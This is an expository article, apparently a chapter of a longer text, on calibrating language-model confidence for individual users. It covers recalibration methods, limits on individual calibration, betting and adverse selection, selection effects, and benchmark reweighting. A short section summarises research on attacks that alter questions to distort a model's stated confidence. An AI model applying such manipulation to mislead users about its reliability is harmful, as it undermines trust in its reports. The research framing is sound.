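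ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, who sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 25 messages per user per week. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that nearly 80% of conversations are about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Many of these conversations have no answer to grade. If five of a user's 25 weekly messages had answers that could be graded, collecting 137 answers would take about half a year, and someone would still have to grade them.

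The feedback users give is a poor substitute for grades. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often leave without comment. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found positive feedback rare and negative feedback frequent later in conversations. Accuracy estimated from this feedback would be too low, as it was with user complaints. *Reading Between the Lines* infers satisfaction from what the user writes next, which works for about 67% of conversations, but a virologist may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

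Correcting a model's confidence can take fewer labels than checking every bin. *MedJev* (2026) tests this on a model that predicts medical outcomes, using *Platt scaling*, which adjusts all confidence values with one S-shaped curve. Every labeled example helps fit that curve, so there is no need to fill each bin separately. Fitting it to 50 examples reduced the ECE of the model's predictions of death in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03. But the model started out badly miscalibrated, which left a lot of room for improvement, and two questions that start with the same confidence still have the same confidence after the adjustment.

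### Recalibrating from a few ungraded questions

Li and colleagues avoid grading the user's answers altogether. The first few questions in a session show roughly what the user asks about, and a developer can learn from other graded questions how well the model does on that kind of material. They train a second, smaller language model, the recalibrator, to make this connection:

1. A program invents a user by picking a few MMLU subjects at random and giving them random shares, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
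2. The main model answers questions from this mixture, and the program grades them. It then computes the mixture's *precision curve*, which gives, for each threshold, the accuracy of all answers with confidence above it.
3. The recalibrator reads 20 questions from the mixture, without answers or grades, and predicts the curve at ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.
4. Training adjusts the recalibrator to bring its prediction closer to the true curve, then moves on to another of 20,000 invented users.

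If the true precision at a threshold is *f* and the prediction is *f̂*, the penalty is

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}5\,(\hat f-f)^2 & \text{if }\hat f>f,\\ (\hat f-f)^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss penalizes overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates because overestimates lead people to trust wrong answers. Suppose that, among mixtures the recalibrator can't distinguish, precision is 80% for half and 90% for the other half. With an ordinary squared error, the recalibrator would learn to predict 85%, but with this loss it learns to predict about 82%.

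The curve also gives the accuracy in each confidence bin. Suppose 85 of the 100 answers with confidence above 70% are right, and 57 of the 60 with confidence above 80% are right. Then 28 of the 40 answers with confidence between 70% and 80% are right, so the system would report 70% for those.

Li and colleagues tested the recalibrator on 2,000 new mixtures for each dataset. They compared it with several precision curves and with *temperature scaling*, which uses a single factor to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

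| Mean ECE on new mixtures | PaLM 2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM 2-Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| One curve for all subjects | 0.082 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| Curve from 20 graded questions | 0.078 | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Recalibrator, 20 ungraded questions | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| True curve of the mixture | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

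For PaLM 2-Large, a Google model, the recalibrator's error on MMLU was 16% lower than the error with temperature scaling or no correction. The paper's introduction describes the 16% as the improvement over the single curve for all subjects, but by these figures that improvement is 35%. Using twenty graded questions gave a higher error than no correction, because twenty are too few to draw a curve from.

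For PaLM 2-Large on MMLU, the recalibrator still removed only about a fifth of the error that the true curve would have removed. It improved on the original confidence for 62% of the mixtures and made it worse for the other 38%. For LLaMA-65B, it improved on the original confidence for 84%.

The curve can also help a user choose a confidence threshold so that at least 90% of the answers she accepts are right. For PaLM 2-Large on MMLU, the recalibrator's threshold met this target on 85% of mixtures, compared with 64% for the single curve. With five questions instead of 20, it met the target on 81%. When the recalibrator was trained with an ordinary squared error, the figure was 68%, so much of the advantage came from using a more cautious training loss. The recalibrator's curves were also closer to the true ones.

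Unlike real people, these invented users are random blends of benchmark subjects. The recalibrator did nearly as well on ten held-out combinations of genre and language in XNLI, but the training data probably contained the same genres in other languages. The method also covers only multiple-choice questions.

### Later methods

*Thermometer* (2024) uses ungraded examples of a task to predict a single temperature for it, instead of a curve. *Zuse* (2026) tested a model for European languages and found that a single temperature reduced the error on only 7 of 11 sources of questions. Temperatures fitted to each source would have ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. The best temperature depended more on the task than on the language, so a user needs a new correction more when switching tasks than when switching languages.

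In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a *probe*, a program that predicts whether a model's answer is right using more information than the model's confidence. They train it on graded questions of one kind, then apply it to the model's answers to 500 ungraded questions of the kind that matters to the user. They use the probe's predictions to fit a rising curve that converts the model's confidence into a better-calibrated one. The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors average out at each confidence level.

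Across six changes of difficulty, task or subject, this lowered the squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a curve fitted to the original grades. When Dey and colleagues adapted one model to harder mathematics problems, however, its error on prealgebra rose even though its overall error fell. Someone who sends 25 messages a week would need 20 weeks to supply 500 questions. Dey and colleagues also need graded answers to the new questions to confirm that a correction has helped.

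*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a model's stated confidence as it answers a stream of questions. The system tracks how spread out the model's token probabilities are and treats a sustained rise in that spread as a sign that the questions have changed. Over the next 50 questions, it compares the model's stated confidence with a self-check, which is the probability the model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer against alternatives. If the two are far apart, the system trains the model to move its stated confidence slightly toward the self-check. For example, if the model states 90% and the self-check is 30%, the system trains it toward 82.5%.

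This reduced the ECE of four small models by 56% to 78%. The researchers chose models whose self-check was better calibrated than their stated confidence. The stream consisted of four blocks of 500 questions, each block from one benchmark, but a person may change the subject from one message to the next, before the system has had 50 questions to adapt. A self-check also cannot reveal a mistake that the model consistently accepts as true.

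Other methods use a record of past answers. *REHEARSE* (2025) puts a scored record of the model's earlier confidence reports before each new question, so that the model can correct a habit such as overstating its confidence. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a predictor on the past answers of many models and found no inherent advantage for a model in predicting whether its own answers are correct. A virology department could therefore pool answers from several models, but someone would have to grade them first.

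A user who tries to persuade a model can worsen its calibration during the conversation, according to *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), which measures the ECE separately at each turn. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) require confidence to be calibrated at each turn and to rise as the conversation supplies more information. Widely used methods struggled with both requirements.

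Research on individual users has also studied their preferences. For most users in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), a ranking of models by the user's own preferences was almost unrelated to the overall ranking. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) shifts an automatic judge's scores to match each user's average rating. This corrects for generous and strict raters, but it doesn't measure how often the answers were true.

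### Calibration on every subset

The virologist might object that her question today is unlike the ones other virologists ask, or even unlike her own earlier ones. Meeting either objection requires calibration on a smaller set of questions. Suppose a model is calibrated on every set of questions, and let *c(x)* be its confidence and *s(x)* its chance of success on question *x*. On the set where *s(x)* is greater than *c(x)*, accuracy would exceed mean confidence, which contradicts calibration unless the set has probability zero. The same argument applies to the set where *s(x)* is less than *c(x)*. So the model's confidence has to equal its chance of success on essentially every question.

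In an example from Dey and colleagues, a model gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right on 80% of them. All the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but to be calibrated on every subset of questions, it would have to give 0% confidence to the answers with this mistake and 100% to the rest.

If a model always gives the same answer to a question, its chance of success *s(x)* is either 0 or 1. Calibration on every subset then requires the model to assign 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. A model whose answers vary can have an 80% chance of success on a question, but each answer it writes is still either right or wrong. A confidence of 80% in a particular answer can therefore be correct only relative to limited information, such as the subject of the question and how the model reasoned.

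### From average to individual calibration

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, study how far calibration can be narrowed toward individual cases when the outcome is a number, such as a neighborhood's crime rate. A forecast for case *x* gives, for every value *y*, the probability *F<sub>x</sub>(y)* that the outcome will be at most *y*. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcome falls below the predicted median half the time, below the predicted 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on. In other words, *F<sub>x</sub>(Y)*, where *Y* is the actual outcome, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

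Calibration can be divided into four kinds, from weakest to strongest. A *deterministic* forecaster always makes the same forecast for the same case, while a *randomized* one chooses its forecast partly by chance.

| Calibration | Must hold on | Deterministic forecaster | Randomized forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All cases together | Achievable | Achievable |
| Group | Each group named in advance | Achievable | Achievable |
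| Adversarial group | Every group above a minimum size, however chosen | Not achievable | Achievable, with caveats |
| Individual | Each single case | Not achievable | Achievable, with caveats |

Multicalibration falls between the second and third rows. Even adversarial group calibration wouldn't guarantee anything to one user of a popular service. If the minimum group size is 1% of all questions, no single user asks enough to count as a group.

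"Not achievable" means that no method can guarantee individual calibration from data. Zhao and colleagues prove that no finite data set can even verify it. The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with answers that are right or wrong, in two worlds where a model gives 80% confidence to every answer. In the first world, each answer has an 80% chance of being right. In the second, a lottery with the same odds has permanently settled which questions the model gets right. The model is individually calibrated in the first world, but in the second its confidence is 20 points too low on the questions it gets right and 80 points too high on those it gets wrong.

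A test set that contains each question once looks the same in both worlds, because the grades in both are a random sequence with about 80% right. Suppose the model passes some test in the first world with probability *κ*. Averaged over all possible lottery results, it also passes in the second world with probability *κ*, so for at least one result it passes with probability *κ* or more, even though it is miscalibrated on every question. This is true no matter how many questions the test uses.

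For adversarial groups, Zhao and colleagues again imagine outcomes that are settled in advance. They divide the cases by whether the outcome is above or below the predicted median. One of these groups contains at least half of all cases, and its outcomes are all on the same side of the median.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) gives a related result for yes-or-no outcomes. If an interval for the chance of a "yes" in a new case has to be valid whatever the distribution, its length has a lower bound that doesn't depend on how much data there is.

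Both results assume that the exact same case almost never recurs. An evaluator of a language model can get around this by asking the same question many times. The grades would vary only in the first world. With an answer key and a random sample of questions, the evaluator could estimate how closely the model's confidence matches the chance that a new answer is right, but this doesn't help the virologist with the answer she already has.

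### Why randomized forecasts don't solve the problem

Suppose the outcome in one case will be 20. A deterministic forecaster that predicts a median of 18 is too low every time. A randomized forecaster might toss a coin and predict either 18 or 22, so the outcome is above its median in half of its forecasts for that case. Nobody can then pick out a group of cases where the forecasts are always too low, because the direction of each error depends on the coin toss.

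An evaluator can also use a finite data set to check a sufficient condition for this kind of calibration. The forecaster draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for each forecast, and the condition is that the forecast gives the actual outcome a value *F<sub>x</sub>(y)* close to *r*. The evaluator needs only one outcome per case to check this. But a useless forecaster can meet the condition by making extremely vague predictions and shifting them at random, so Zhao and colleagues also reward forecasts concentrated near the outcome. On crime-rate data, giving more weight to individual calibration improved calibration in the worst-calibrated groups but made the forecasts vaguer.

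The method works because a forecast of a number can be too high or too low, whereas confidence in a right answer can only be too low, because it can't exceed 100%. If the model randomly states 70% or 90% for a right answer, it is underconfident by 20 points on average, and it could close the gap only by stating 100% every time. More generally, the average of its random confidence values must equal *s(x)* on every question, which is as hard as meeting the original requirement. Zhao and colleagues leave right-or-wrong outcomes to future work because their definition relies on a distribution function that has no natural counterpart for discrete outcomes.

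Randomized forecasts might help when a user asks for a quantity and the model answers with a range. Even then, the calibration guarantee applies to all the ranges the model might have given, taken together, and the user sees only one. Averaging several ranges to get a steadier answer removes the guarantee.

### What a developer can promise a user

A developer can promise the virologist that the model is calibrated across users who ask questions like hers, so that answers it gives them with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Evidence for this is much easier to collect than evidence about her alone, because one graded answer from each of 137 such users would be enough for one confidence bin. But the model can be calibrated for the group and still miscalibrated for every user in it, because errors can cancel across users just as they do across subjects. A developer who has many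 graded answers from each of some of these users can measure how much accuracy varies between users and publish that with the average.

If the virologist reports whether each answer turned out to be right, the system can keep adjusting its confidence, so the developer can promise that it will be calibrated on her questions. That promise covers her long-run average rather than any single answer, and it depends on her noticing the mistakes.

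The way a system displays its confidence can also mislead users. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good overall. A virologist who sees "83%" next to an answer could easily think it was measured for that answer, when the evidence for it comes from many answers to other people's questions.

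## Questions chosen to exploit a model's confidence

Someone can profit from a model's misplaced confidence just by choosing which questions to ask, without tampering with the model or rewording any question.

### A bet at the stated confidence

Suppose that for each answer its model gives, a company sells a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is wrong. An answer given with 80% confidence should be wrong 20% of the time, so its ticket costs 20 cents. The model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and is right on 800, so it is calibrated. But it is right on only 50 of the 100 questions about tax law.

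| Tickets sold on | Tickets | Wrong answers | Company receives | Company pays | Result per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 200 | $200 | $200 | 0 |
| Tax law | 100 | 50 | $20 | $50 | −30 cents |
| Everything else | 900 | 150 | $180 | $150 | +3.3 cents |

The company breaks even as long as customers buy tickets on the whole mix of subjects. A customer who knows that tax law is the weak subject buys only tax law tickets, and the company loses 30 cents on each one. The $30 it earns on other subjects covers the losses on only 100 of these tickets.

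In general, a ticket on an answer with confidence *p* costs 1 − *p*. If the model is right on a fraction *s* of the answers that the counterparty picks, the company pays out 1 − *s* on average, so its loss per ticket is

$$(1-s)-(1-p)=p-s,$$

which is the overconfidence gap on those answers. Where the model is underconfident, the counterparty would want the opposite ticket, which costs *p* and pays $1 if the answer is right.

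If the company sells both kinds of ticket, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average profit per question, in dollars, of a bettor who sees only the model's confidence and knows how accurate the model is at each confidence level. Here that profit is zero. A bettor who also sees the subject makes 30 cents on each tax question and 3.3 cents on each of the others. The average is 6 cents, which is the weighted average of the subjects' ECEs. A bettor who already knows whether each answer is right makes 20 cents on the right ones and 80 cents on the wrong ones, or 32 cents on average. That profit isn't evidence of a fault in the model, because this bettor selects by correctness.

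*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) proposes offering such bets as insurance against bad forecasts. In its example, Alice gains $10 if a medical product works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if the product works and to receive $6 if it doesn't, which leaves her with $4 either way. If the real chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. If Alice already knows that the product won't work, she can take the bet just to collect the $6.

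### Adverse selection

Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. An insurer that charges everyone the same premium attracts people who know they are likely to claim. Raising the price may not help. If half the tickets sold were on tax law, a third of all tickets would pay out, and the company would have to charge 33 cents to break even. Customers who wanted protection on other subjects would then pay 33 cents for a ticket worth 17. As they left, the share of tax law tickets would grow and the break-even price would rise toward 50 cents.

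Charging a separate price for tax law would remove this opportunity. That amounts to group calibration, and it works only until the counterparty finds another group of questions that the model is weak on and the company hasn't listed.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, are also well calibrated on average while letting some traders profit by choosing which contracts to trade. *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that research continues to find this average calibration across many domains. The paper also assumes that some traders act on better information, and examines how much of the price movement they account for. As these traders buy, they push the price toward the right value, which limits their profit. A language model's confidence doesn't change when someone bets against it, unless a developer updates the model.

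### A bank whose customers know its mistakes

Zhao and colleagues simulated a bank being exploited in this way. A program predicts each applicant's creditworthiness, and the bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of falling below its minimum is 25% or less. The bank loses 3 units on each unqualified applicant it approves.

The simulation compared customers who applied at random with customers who applied only when they expected to gain. The second group knew their own creditworthiness and used earlier customers' results to learn when applying was worthwhile. The simulation also compared conventionally trained forecasters, recalibrated to be right on average, with randomized forecasters trained mainly for individual calibration.

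With random customers, the individually calibrated forecasters earned the bank less than the standard ones, because average calibration was already sufficient. They did much better than the standard ones when customers exploited the bank's mistakes, and fewer unqualified people applied. Recalibrating the standard forecasters to be calibrated on average made little difference to this comparison. A bank that tested its forecasters only on random applicants would therefore have picked the wrong one for customers who choose when to apply.

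Zhao and colleagues' definition of individual calibration limits to 25% the chance that a given applicant is both unqualified and approved. They overstate this protection when they conclude that it prevents exploitation, with at most 25% of approvals going to unqualified people whoever applies. If only unqualified people applied, every approval would be a mistake, but the bank would approve at most a quarter of applicants. Its average loss would be at most 0.75 units per applicant, whereas with a forecaster that always made the same mistakes it could lose the full 3. The protection also depends on people applying only once, as they do in the simulation. Someone with a 25% chance of approval who could apply four times, with a new random forecast each time, would have a 68% chance of being approved.

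As explained earlier, randomization of this kind doesn't help with a language model's right-or-wrong answers.

### Selection without an opponent

A system can select for overconfidence by accident. Many systems have a language model write several answers to a question and show the user the one with the highest confidence. That answer may rank first because it is good or because its confidence is too high.

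*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect. If people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. It shrinks slowly as the gaps between the options' true values grow, to 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. These last two figures come from a 2007 correction to the paper, which had originally printed 0.22 and 0.05.

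Suppose a language model's chance of answering a question correctly averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between questions. The model writes several answers to each question, all with the same chance of being right. A program estimates that chance separately for each answer, with independent errors that also have a standard deviation of 10 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum of such errors as 1.03 standard deviations for 4 answers and 1.77 for 16. The highest estimate for each question will therefore average about 70% with 4 answers and 78% with 16, although the answers given those estimates will still be right only 60% of the time on average.

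These raw estimates are right on average for each question, but they aren't calibrated. Because of regression to the mean, answers with an estimate of 80% are right only about 70% of the time. Moving every estimate halfway toward 60% corrects this.

| Answer shown | Mean confidence, raw estimates | Mean confidence, calibrated estimates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 60% | 60% | 60% |
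| Highest of 4 | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Highest of 16 | 78% | 69% | 60% |

Calibration only halves the error. As shown earlier, a calibrated model stays calibrated under selection by confidence when an answer's chance of being kept depends only on its own confidence. Here that chance also depends on the confidence of the other answers to the same question, which is evidence of how hard the question is. If one answer has 69% confidence and the other 15 are spread around 60%, the question is probably harder than the 69% suggests. A system could use all 16 estimates to set the confidence it shows. At the least, its developer should measure calibration on the answers that users see.

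Real candidate answers differ in quality, so choosing among them can raise accuracy. The gain depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *SCATR* (2026) reports that choosing by token probabilities often does little better than picking at random, and suggests that models are too confident in wrong answers and not confident enough in right ones.

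A rule that rewards high confidence can cause overconfidence even without random error. Suppose a system may act on its own only when it reports at least 90% confidence, but its real chance of success is 70%. Every output that qualifies is overconfident by at least 20 points, and choosing the one with the highest reported confidence maximizes the gap. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which calibration suffers even if the program that scores the outputs has no noise.

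In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the effect can get when a program has many options to choose from. They simulated placing refugees in cities, using data built so that no placement could do better than a random one. A model that predicts employment then chose the placements, and the usual evaluation, which relies on such a model's predictions, reported gains of around 60%. They also prove that spurious gains can be large even when the predictive model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. The model's errors may be small across those data, but the program tends to select the cases where they are large and favorable.

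The remedy is to measure the result on cases that weren't used to make the choice. Hu and Tang studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

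### Forecasting against a hostile sequence

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe a game in which an opponent called Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes, such as rainy and dry days, to make a forecaster look poorly calibrated. The forecaster learns the result of each forecast before making the next one. Nature can beat a forecaster who can't randomize, but one who can is able to bring the stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as anyone likes.

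An adversary who controls the weather can defeat a predictable forecaster by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 points. Suppose instead that the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The adversary has to set the weather before seeing the toss, so in the long run it rains about equally often after both forecasts. If it rains on half of all days, both forecasts are off by only about 1 point, and if it rains more often, the forecaster can move to higher values.

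*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that such a strategy always exists. Suppose Nature had to announce its plan, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value, which would make the forecasts nearly calibrated whatever the plan. The minimax theorem, which applies to games where one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomized strategy does as well against every plan, even when Nature announces nothing.

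The opponent may know everything about the method except the random draws. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that the best general guarantee for randomized forecasts is an error proportional to 1/√*T* after *T* forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

A developer could apply this to a language model by adding a program that adjusts the reported confidence after each graded answer. If an opponent asked only questions that the model gets wrong, the reported confidence would soon fall toward 0%. But someone has to grade every answer promptly, which would be impractical for most services.

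Forecasts can also meet the guarantee while being as uninformative as those of the model that always answers 70%. In an example from Foster and Vohra, dry and rainy days alternate, so a constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated. A forecaster who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy one is far more useful, but is off by 10 points every time.

Forecasts can be calibrated over a whole sequence but not on parts of it. If the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on even-numbered and odd-numbered days separately. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, when the forecast is still 50%. A forecaster can avoid this error by also keeping the forecasts calibrated on the days that follow two dry ones. Foster and Vohra describe methods that do this for any list of such rules, even an infinite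 one, as long as each rule picks out days using only what has already happened. As with multicalibration, the guarantee covers only the rules on the list.

If the company that sells tickets adjusted the model's confidence using all 1,000 questions, the model would stay calibrated overall, but the counterparty would keep winning on tax law. The company has to use the results of the bets instead. Zhao and Ermon's method does this by adding a safety margin to each forecast, which makes every bet slightly worse for the customer. With a margin of 10 points, for example, a 20-cent ticket would cost 30 cents. The method widens the margin when the forecaster has been losing money and narrows it when the forecaster has been winning.

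They prove that if the size of each bet is limited, the forecaster's average loss per bet goes to zero however the customers choose their bets. The proven rate is slow, since halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many bets, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The margins that protect against dishonest customers were usually small in their simulations, but honest customers pay them too.

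### Attacks on the wording

An attacker can also alter a question so that the model's confidence no longer matches how likely its answer is to be correct, even on a subject where the model is normally well calibrated. Testing calibration by subject won't reveal this weakness if the test contains only unaltered questions.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) found that an attacker can raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal such attacks, and the paper describes them as hard to detect. The paper's main example is an image classifier.

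*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied attacks on the confidence that language models state in words. The attacks seriously distorted that confidence and could also affect the answers. Most of the defenses the researchers tried either didn't help or made the problem worse. The models tested are now at least a year old, so the results don't establish how vulnerable current models are.

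A limited search found no study of the simpler strategy, in which people or programs choose unaltered questions to exploit a deployed language model's confidence. Benchmark builders do something similar when they keep the questions that models get wrong, but most of them ignore the models' confidence. The bank example also differs, since its customers were simulated and it forecast a number.

Researchers could measure how much an opponent gains by choosing the questions, using an experiment that would be easy to set up. They could give participants a large pool of ordinary questions and some examples of the model's past answers, then pay them according to the overconfidence gap on the new questions they pick. The researchers would compare that gap with the gap on a random sample from the same pool. Participants would have to choose before seeing the model's answers to those questions, because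 otherwise they could pick its mistakes.

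## Reweighting a benchmark toward the questions of interest

A developer who knows roughly what users ask can sometimes estimate a model's calibration on their questions without grading new answers. The developer takes a benchmark whose answers are already graded and counts some questions more than others. If mathematics questions are twice as common among users' questions as on the benchmark, each mathematics answer counts twice.

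Let *D* be the benchmark and *T* the target, meaning the distribution of questions the developer cares about. The *importance weight* of a question is its frequency in the target divided by its frequency on the benchmark:

$$w(x)=\frac{T(x)}{D(x)}.$$

Since *T(x)* = *w(x)D(x)*, the average of any quantity *h* over the target equals a weighted average over the benchmark:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[h]=\sum_x T(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x D(x)\,w(x)\,h(x)=\mathbb{E}_D[w\,h].$$

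The same *h(x)* appears on both sides, so the method corrects only for covariate shift. If *h(x)* is the model's chance of answering question *x* correctly, that chance must be the same for users as on the benchmark.

To estimate the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts answers into confidence bins as usual and applies the weights inside each bin. With *c<sub>i</sub>* for the confidence in answer *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *W<sub>m</sub>* for the total weight in bin *m*,

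$$\mathrm{acc}^w_m=\frac{\sum_{i\in m}w_i\,y_i}{W_m},\qquad \mathrm{conf}^w_m=\frac{\sum_{i\in m}w_i\,c_i}{W_m},\qquad \mathrm{ECE}^w=\sum_m\frac{W_m}{\sum_j W_j}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}^w_m-\mathrm{conf}^w_m\big|.$$

### What the weights cost

The earlier model gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right on 90% of history questions and 70% of mathematics questions. The benchmark has 500 of each, but 20% of users' questions are about history and 80% are about mathematics. Each history question therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each mathematics question gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

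| Topic | Questions | Right answers | Weight | Weighted questions | Weighted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 500 | 450 | 0.4 | 200 | 180 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 350 | 1.6 | 800 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | | 1,000 | 740 |

The weighted answers give an accuracy of 74% and an ECE of 0.06, the same as the direct calculation for this mix.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on the answers with large weights. A common rule of thumb is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as informative:

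$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{500\times 0.4^2+500\times 1.6^2}\approx 735.$$

The rule works well here. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, close to the 1.6 points expected from an ordinary sample of 735 answers.

The loss is small because the benchmark has many mathematics questions. If it had only 20 mathematics questions and 980 on history, each mathematics answer would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be about 31. Each confidence bin also has its own effective sample size, which can be very small even when the overall one is large enough.

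### Topics the benchmark leaves out

Suppose 20% of users' questions are about history, 60% about mathematics and 20% about law, but the benchmark has no law questions. The weight for law would be 0.2 divided by zero, and there would be no graded law answers to apply it to.

The evaluator could reweight the other two topics to 25% and 75%, which gives an accuracy of 75%. But using that figure for all users amounts to guessing that the model is right on 75% of law questions. If its accuracy on law is *L*, its accuracy on users' questions is

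$$0.2\times 90\%+0.6\times 70\%+0.2\,L=60\%+0.2\,L,$$

which could be anything from 60% to 80%. If the model also gives 80% confidence to its law answers, its overconfidence gap is somewhere between 0 and 20 points. Only graded law answers can narrow that range.

Some benchmarks have little in common with what people ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. By a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but 0.057 between those prompts and the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result. The paper concludes that finding no harm on such a benchmark is no evidence about deployment without a further assumption linking the two. The gap is expected because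 these benchmarks are meant to be unusual, and low average similarity doesn't prove that there is no overlap. But a developer who reweighted them toward ordinary use would be relying on very few prompts.

### Weights from topic shares

The simplest way to get weights is to sort the benchmark's questions by topic and divide each topic's share of users' questions by its share of the benchmark, as in the example. Survey researchers call this *post-stratification*. It gives every question in a topic the same weight, even though questions within a topic differ.

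Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show when a single weight is enough. Let *z* be the topic of question *x*. If the questions within each topic have the same distribution in both places, then

$$\frac{T(x)}{D(x)}=\frac{T(z)\,D(x\mid z)}{D(z)\,D(x\mid z)}=\frac{T(z)}{D(z)}.$$

In one of their examples, a hospital that wants help with predictions reveals only the share of patients who have a sensitive trait, not which patients have it. An AI company could similarly publish each topic's share of its traffic, and outsiders could reweight a benchmark without seeing anyone's messages.

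An error in the shares usually has a limited effect on the estimate. If mathematics makes up 70% of users' questions instead of the assumed 80%, the true accuracy is 76% and the estimate is off by 2 points. This error is the 10-point error in the share times the 20-point difference in accuracy between the topics.

Differences within a topic matter more, because reweighting by topic does not correct for them. If users' mathematics questions are harder than the benchmark's, and the model gets only 55% of them right, its accuracy on all users' questions is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 55% = 62%, but the reweighted estimate is still 74%. Splitting mathematics by difficulty would help, but finer categories leave fewer graded answers in each and tend to make the weights more uneven.

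Researchers have begun to reweight language model benchmarks in this way. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sampled benchmark questions in several ways, including one based on Chatbot Arena, and tested 15 open models in English. Switching from a random mix to the Chatbot Arena mix changed each model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points but reversed the order of the top two. Qwen3-Next-80B led Qwen3-30B 73.4% to 72.6% on the random mix and trailed it 72.7% to 74.4% on the Chatbot Arena mix. The differences are small, so chance may explain the reversal. In Korean, the same switch lowered the accuracy of all six Qwen models by 3 to 6 points.

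Some evaluators choose the weights themselves instead of measuring usage. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four tasks into a weighted score, and acknowledges that its weights are not the only reasonable choice and that four tasks can't represent everything people do with these models. It also reports that the right answer in its original version of TruthfulQA was always option A. A program that always chose A would have scored 100%, and no choice of weights could have fixed that flaw. Both papers reweight accuracy. To reweight calibration in the same way, a developer would need the model's confidence on each question.

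### Weights from a classifier

When nobody has sorted the questions by topic, a developer can train a program to tell benchmark questions from users' questions. No grades are necessary for this. Suppose the program sees equal numbers of each, and let *g(x)* be the probability that question *x* came from the benchmark. Then

$$g(x)=\frac{D(x)}{D(x)+T(x)}=\frac{1}{1+w(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{1-g(x)}{g(x)}.$$

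A benchmark question with *g* = 20% looks four times as typical of users as of the benchmark, and gets a weight of 4.

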